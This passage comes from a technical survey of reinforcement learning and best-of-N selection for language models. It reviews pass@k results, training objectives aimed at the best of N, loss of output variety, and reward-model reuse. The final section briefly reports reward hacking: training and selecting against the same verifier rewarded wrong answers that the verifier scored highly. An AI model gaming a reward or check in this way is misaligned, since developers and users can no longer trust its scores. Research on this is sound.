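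The effect of longer training is also in dispute. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer than usual on varied tasks and periodically reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to a recent version of the trained policy. It reported gains over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks where the base model failed at every $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues had seen pass@256 fall as training continued, but they left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the tasks and on how the developer controls the training.

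### What training can add

Training can help with a hard problem in three ways, and they differ in how far they go beyond selection.

Training can concentrate probability on answers that the base model already gives. The trained model then needs fewer samples, but selecting from the base model's samples with a perfect checker would find the same answers. Current methods don't capture all of this gain. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and for each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

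Training can also improve a model repeatedly until it produces answers the base model almost never gives. This requires some answers to score better than others before any is fully right. Suppose a solution has six steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then produces a complete solution about once in a million draws. If a checker can assess each step, about ten attempts per step are enough, or 60 in all. Training can use this partial credit to learn the steps one after another, but block-by-block selection can use it too. When only the final answer is scored, neither method gets any signal from the first five steps.

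The third possibility, that the model applies what it learns on one problem to another, has no equivalent in selection. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, a 50% chance of at least one correct answer takes 693 draws instead of about 693,000, even though training never included a correct answer to that problem.

Dragoi and colleagues found some evidence of transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on versions that differed from the training set. Average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 17.9%, and the share of problems solved at least 80% of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. In another experiment, training on equations and polynomial multiplication raised accuracy on integration from 49.7% to 59.7%. However, many of the problems were probably already within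 the base model's reach. Transfer can also be harmful. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got worse at programming after training on mathematics.

A developer can also train the model on solutions from a stronger model. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, and before each round of reinforcement learning they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems. The model being trained had solved half of these problems only rarely and the other half not once in 256 draws. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. Both gains depend on a teacher that can already solve such problems.

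### Training on a single problem at test time

Some methods train on the problem the user wants solved. The system samples answers, scores them, updates the weights and repeats, then returns the best answer it found. This is training because the weights change, but it resembles search because the computation serves one problem and the developer can discard the new weights afterwards. Since the computation isn't spread over later prompts, these methods make sense mainly for problems whose solutions are very valuable.

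The method works most naturally when answers have graded scores, such as the running time of a program. Each round can then improve on the last, and the gains compound as in repeated best-of-N. With a right-or-wrong score and a very small $p$, the updates have no correct answers to reinforce.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, worked around this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three of the six problems. It generated variations of each problem and trained on those it could prove while searching for a full solution to the original. The variations supplied rewards that the original could not, so the system relied on transfer from related problems even when the goal was to solve a single one.

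Other methods use no checker and instead reward answers that match the model's most common one. This can help when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer. On a problem the model rarely solves, its most common answer is usually wrong, and training makes that wrong answer more common.

A faulty checker also does more damage here than in selection. Suppose that one answer in a million is right and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes the check. About 99% of accepted answers are then wrong, so the first one that training reinforces is almost certainly wrong too. Later rounds draw more answers like it, which makes finding the right answer even less likely.

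## Training a model whose answers will be selected from

Ordinary preference training raises the average score of a single answer, but best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring answer in a batch. Training can therefore improve a model's average answer and still make the selected answers worse.

### Average scores and top scores

Suppose training raises the mean of a policy's scores from 0 to 1 but lowers their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. If the scores are Gaussian, the expected highest score among $N$ samples is the mean plus $m_N$ standard deviations, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws.

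| $N$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.41 |

The untrained policy takes the lead at 28 draws. The trained policy scores higher at every quantile up to the 97.7th percentile and lower only above it, but at $N=64$ about 77% of winners come from that top 2.3%. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, apply the quantile formula for best-of-N to the difference between two policies. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the average change that training makes to the score at quantile $u$, the trained model's lead under best-of-N is

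$$\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Training does not have to reduce the spread of scores. If the base policy's scores are Gaussian, the tilted policy's scores have the same standard deviation, so its lead over the base policy would be the same at every $N$. Experiments are needed to tell whether real training behaves like this.

### Loss of variety

One reason to expect narrower output is that preference training exaggerates majorities. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base policy gives both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher by $\log 1.5$, so the tilted policy favours A by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a result of this kind for both RLHF and DPO, and notes that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01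 and 0.1.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model's answers lose at each stage of training. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety. Think is the version that reasons before it answers, and Instruct answers directly.

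| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Fine-tuning on examples removed the most variety, especially in Think, whose examples came from only two teacher models. DPO then had little left to remove in Think, so how harmful DPO looks depends on the training that came before it. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept nearly all the variety on average. But on grade-school mathematics, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. On these problems, the 16 answers from a fully trained model amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones. The wording still varied, so someone who only skims the samples can miss the loss.

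Some of this loss of variety doesn't harm selection, because the model is only giving fewer wrong answers. To separate this from the loss of varied correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. On a test of instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the reduction remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38% did.

Narrowing is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also produce more varied output than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct too much or too little variety.

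### The objective for the best of N

The direct remedy is to train for the score that the user will receive:

$$J_N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi}\Big[\max_i \hat r(y_i)\Big]$$

A KL penalty can be subtracted as usual. Since the $N$ answers are independent, the probability of the whole batch is a product, and the gradient of its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla J_N = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat r(y_j) \sum_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\Big]$$

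This update is correct on average but very noisy, because it credits all $N$ answers with the score of the best. To reduce the noise, we can subtract from each answer's credit the best score among the others. That score does not depend on the answer in question, and $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero, so the expected update stays the same:

$$\nabla J_N = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\max_j \hat r(y_j) - \max_{j\neq i} \hat r(y_j)\Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\Big]$$

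Each answer's weight is now the amount by which it raises the maximum score. For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first answer gets a weight of 0.2 and the others get zero. GRPO would also reinforce the answer that scored 0.5 and push the model away from the other two.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses a related rule that scales an answer's training signal by $N F(y)^{N-1}$. At $N=64$, this factor is about 34 at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the median. Training then barely penalizes poor answers, so the policy can try risky approaches as long as some succeed.

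With right-or-wrong scores, the objective becomes $1-(1-p)^N$, and its gradient is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. For $N=32$, the multiplier is 23 on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and about 0.00000001 on one that it solves half the time. In ordinary training, the multiplier is 1 for both. Training for the best of N therefore concentrates on hard problems, but the model still cannot learn from a batch that contains no right answer.

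### Four ways to apply it

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) run the whole selection procedure during training. The model writes 32 answers, a learned verifier picks one, and the update depends on whether that answer is correct. On MATH, this raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B from 26.8% to 30.8%. A variant that selected answers by true correctness instead of the verifier's choice raised pass@32 from 60% to 67%. On programming problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while one of their methods raised it to 67.1%.

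Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, leave the training algorithm alone and change the reward. They prove that for any selection procedure there is a transformed reward for which ordinary KL-regularised training finds the best policy. Their practical version has three steps:

1. Draw 100 base-policy answers to each training prompt and use them to convert a new answer's score into a quantile $u$.
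2. Replace the quantile with $e^{10u}$.
3. Train with PPO on the result.

Because of the exponential, an answer gains more reward by moving from the 90th percentile to the very top than by moving from the bottom to the 90th. The team compared best-of-4 from each trained model with best-of-4 from the base model, using a larger model as the judge. The win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. A developer worried about repeated jailbreak attempts can instead use a transformation that emphasises the worst answers.

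Max@k training keeps the original scores but changes how it turns a group of them into a training signal. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) take every subset of $k$ answers that contains a given answer, and give that answer the average of the subsets' highest scores, up to a constant factor. With $k=2$, the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.70, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.50. After GRPO's normalisation, the second-best answer has a weight of zero, compared with +0.4 under the original scores, and the two worst answers have the same weight.

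They tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, adding a correction for reusing answers from a slightly older policy. The table gives the average share of tests passed by one answer and by the best of 128 answers.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
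| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, training with max@k slightly improved the best answer but somewhat lowered the quality of single answers. The differences at 128 draws are small, perhaps because training drew only eight answers per problem and so could not represent the best of more than eight. Several other best-of-N objectives in the same experiment ended below the untrained model at 128 draws, so the choice of estimator matters as much as the objective.

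Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trained several policies instead of one. If five approaches to a problem are equally likely, five independent draws include all of them only 3.8% of the time. They therefore trained five adapters, which are small sets of added weights on one shared model, and drew one answer from each. On Sudoku, the chance that at least one of the five answers was right rose from 74.2% to 80.3%. A single adapter with five times the capacity stayed at 74.2%. All five adapters were right on only 6% of the puzzles, and exactly one was right on 44%, so they had learned to complement each other. This method fixes the number of draws during training, whereas the other methods let the developer change $N$ later.

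### Estimating the tail from a few samples

Computing the best-of-128 objective directly takes at least 128 answers to every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, avoid this with the idea behind their tail-guided search, that the upper end of the score distribution looks Gaussian. They draw 64 answers, take the top quarter, and compute its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a Gaussian tail, the expected best of 128 is about $\mu + 2.7\sigma$. An answer in the top quarter with score $s$ then gets a weight proportional to

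$$(s - t) + \frac{2.7}{2\sigma}\big[(s-\mu)^2 - (t-\mu)^2\big]$$

where $t$ is the lowest score in that quarter. The first term favours answers above the threshold, and the second favours those that widen the tail upwards. The team sets negative weights to zero and subtracts the group's average. With Gaussian scores, only about the top 7% of answers start with a positive weight, or roughly four of the 64.

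They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also selected and scored the answers to 250 test prompts.

| Training method | $N=1$ | $N=8$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, scores centred only | −1.13 | 6.73 | 12.15 |
| GRPO, scores also divided by their standard deviation | 0.45 | 7.69 | 13.12 |
| Strongest earlier best-of-N method at $N=128$ | −1.45 | 6.87 | 12.51 |
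| Tail extrapolation | 0.58 | 8.24 | 13.72 |

In the main comparison, with the first row, the new method raised the best-of-128 score from 12.15 to 13.72. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a separate language model used as a judge, preferred the new method's selected answers on 152 prompts and GRPO's on 98. But the single-answer score rose even more, by 1.71 points, so the gain is not specific to the highest-scoring answers.

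The second row is the fairer baseline, because standard GRPO includes the division. Tail extrapolation leads it by only 0.13 points with one answer, 0.55 with eight and 0.59 with 128. The lead grows with the number of answers, as it should for an objective aimed at the upper tail. But it is modest, since standard GRPO would reach the same score with about 190 draws instead of 128, based on interpolation between the team's results. The judge's preference also shrank to 136 against 114, a difference that chance could easily explain.

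The results on Qwen3-4B are stronger evidence of a tail effect. The lead grew from 0.80 points with one answer to 3.54 with 128, although Li and colleagues compared tail extrapolation only with the weaker form of GRPO on that model. They also compared the direction of the updates with a gradient computed from 512 answers per prompt. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.76 for tail extrapolation and 0.18 for GRPO with centred scores.

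Raising the training target from the best of 128 to the best of 512 reduced the gain at 512 draws from 1.52 points to 0.46. With 64 samples, an estimate of the best of 512 is probably too noisy to train on.

### Whether the gains last as N grows

Wang and Ying show most clearly that training can improve a model's single outputs and still leave it worse than the original under selection. They compared SD3.5-M, an open image generator, with versions trained by up to four reinforcement-learning methods, drawing 128 images per prompt. The trained models kept about the same lead at every $N$ when the aim was to match human taste, but their lead shrank as scores approached the maximum when the image had to contain specified text.

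The lead reversed on prompts that combine several objects, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". A vision-language model checked each requirement, and each image received a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| FlowGRPO, released version | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.666 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.651 | 0.700 |

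FlowGRPO adapts GRPO to image generators. Its lead over the original model had disappeared by 64 draws. On the most complex prompts, training barely changed image quality with one draw, but all four trained models were worse than the original at 128 draws.

The team ruled out some simple explanations for the reversal. It also appeared when one model selected the images and another scored them, so it was not specific to one scorer, and stopping training earlier did not prevent it. Loss of variety seems to be only part of the cause, because QUPO's images varied less than the original model's but its best images scored higher.

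QUPO, the team's own method, trains for a weighted sum of the best-of-1 to best-of-16 scores. Training for best-of-16 alone also avoided the reversal, but scored only 0.191 with a single image. Including budgets above 16 did not improve results further, even at 128 draws. On a second benchmark, the scores at 128 draws were 0.856 for QUPO, 0.854 for the original model and 0.823 for FlowGRPO. QUPO therefore mostly preserved the original model's best results, and its clear advantage over that model was at small $N$.

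These experiments used images, but the crossover resembles what Yue and colleagues found for reasoning, where base models overtook trained ones at large $k$. A developer who intends to use both methods should therefore compare checkpoints at the $N$ planned for deployment, because the checkpoint with the best single answers may not be the best at that $N$.

### Optimising twice against the same reward model

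Using one reward model for both training and selection multiplies the optimization pressure on it. If training reproduced best-of-256 exactly, selecting the best of 64 answers from the trained model would be equivalent to best-of-16,384 from the base policy. As in an earlier example, that is enough for the reward model's rare errors to make the result worse than a single draw, although neither step would be enough alone.

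Using the same reward model for training and selection can be harmless. If its errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, selection gains as much true reward after training as it did before. Reuse is risky when the errors are concentrated in unusual answers that score very highly, because training for the upper tail gives those answers the largest weights.

When Chow and colleagues trained Gemma on the verifier's scores and then selected answers with the same verifier, the results were poor, which they attribute to reward hacking. The model achieved the 30.8% reported above when they used the verifier only to select answers and based the reward on true correctness. Wrong answers that the verifier scored highly then received no reward, so training discouraged them. Training on true correctness without verifier selection helped less. The combined method needs known answers for training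 problems, but not after deployment.

For open-ended requests there is usually no such check. A developer can select with a second reward model trained on different data, which helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to the reward model's estimated uncertainty about that answer. Either way, a judge other than the training reward model has to evaluate the final answers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a lead of 0.59 points on the reward model's scale corresponded to a 54% win rate with the independent judge.
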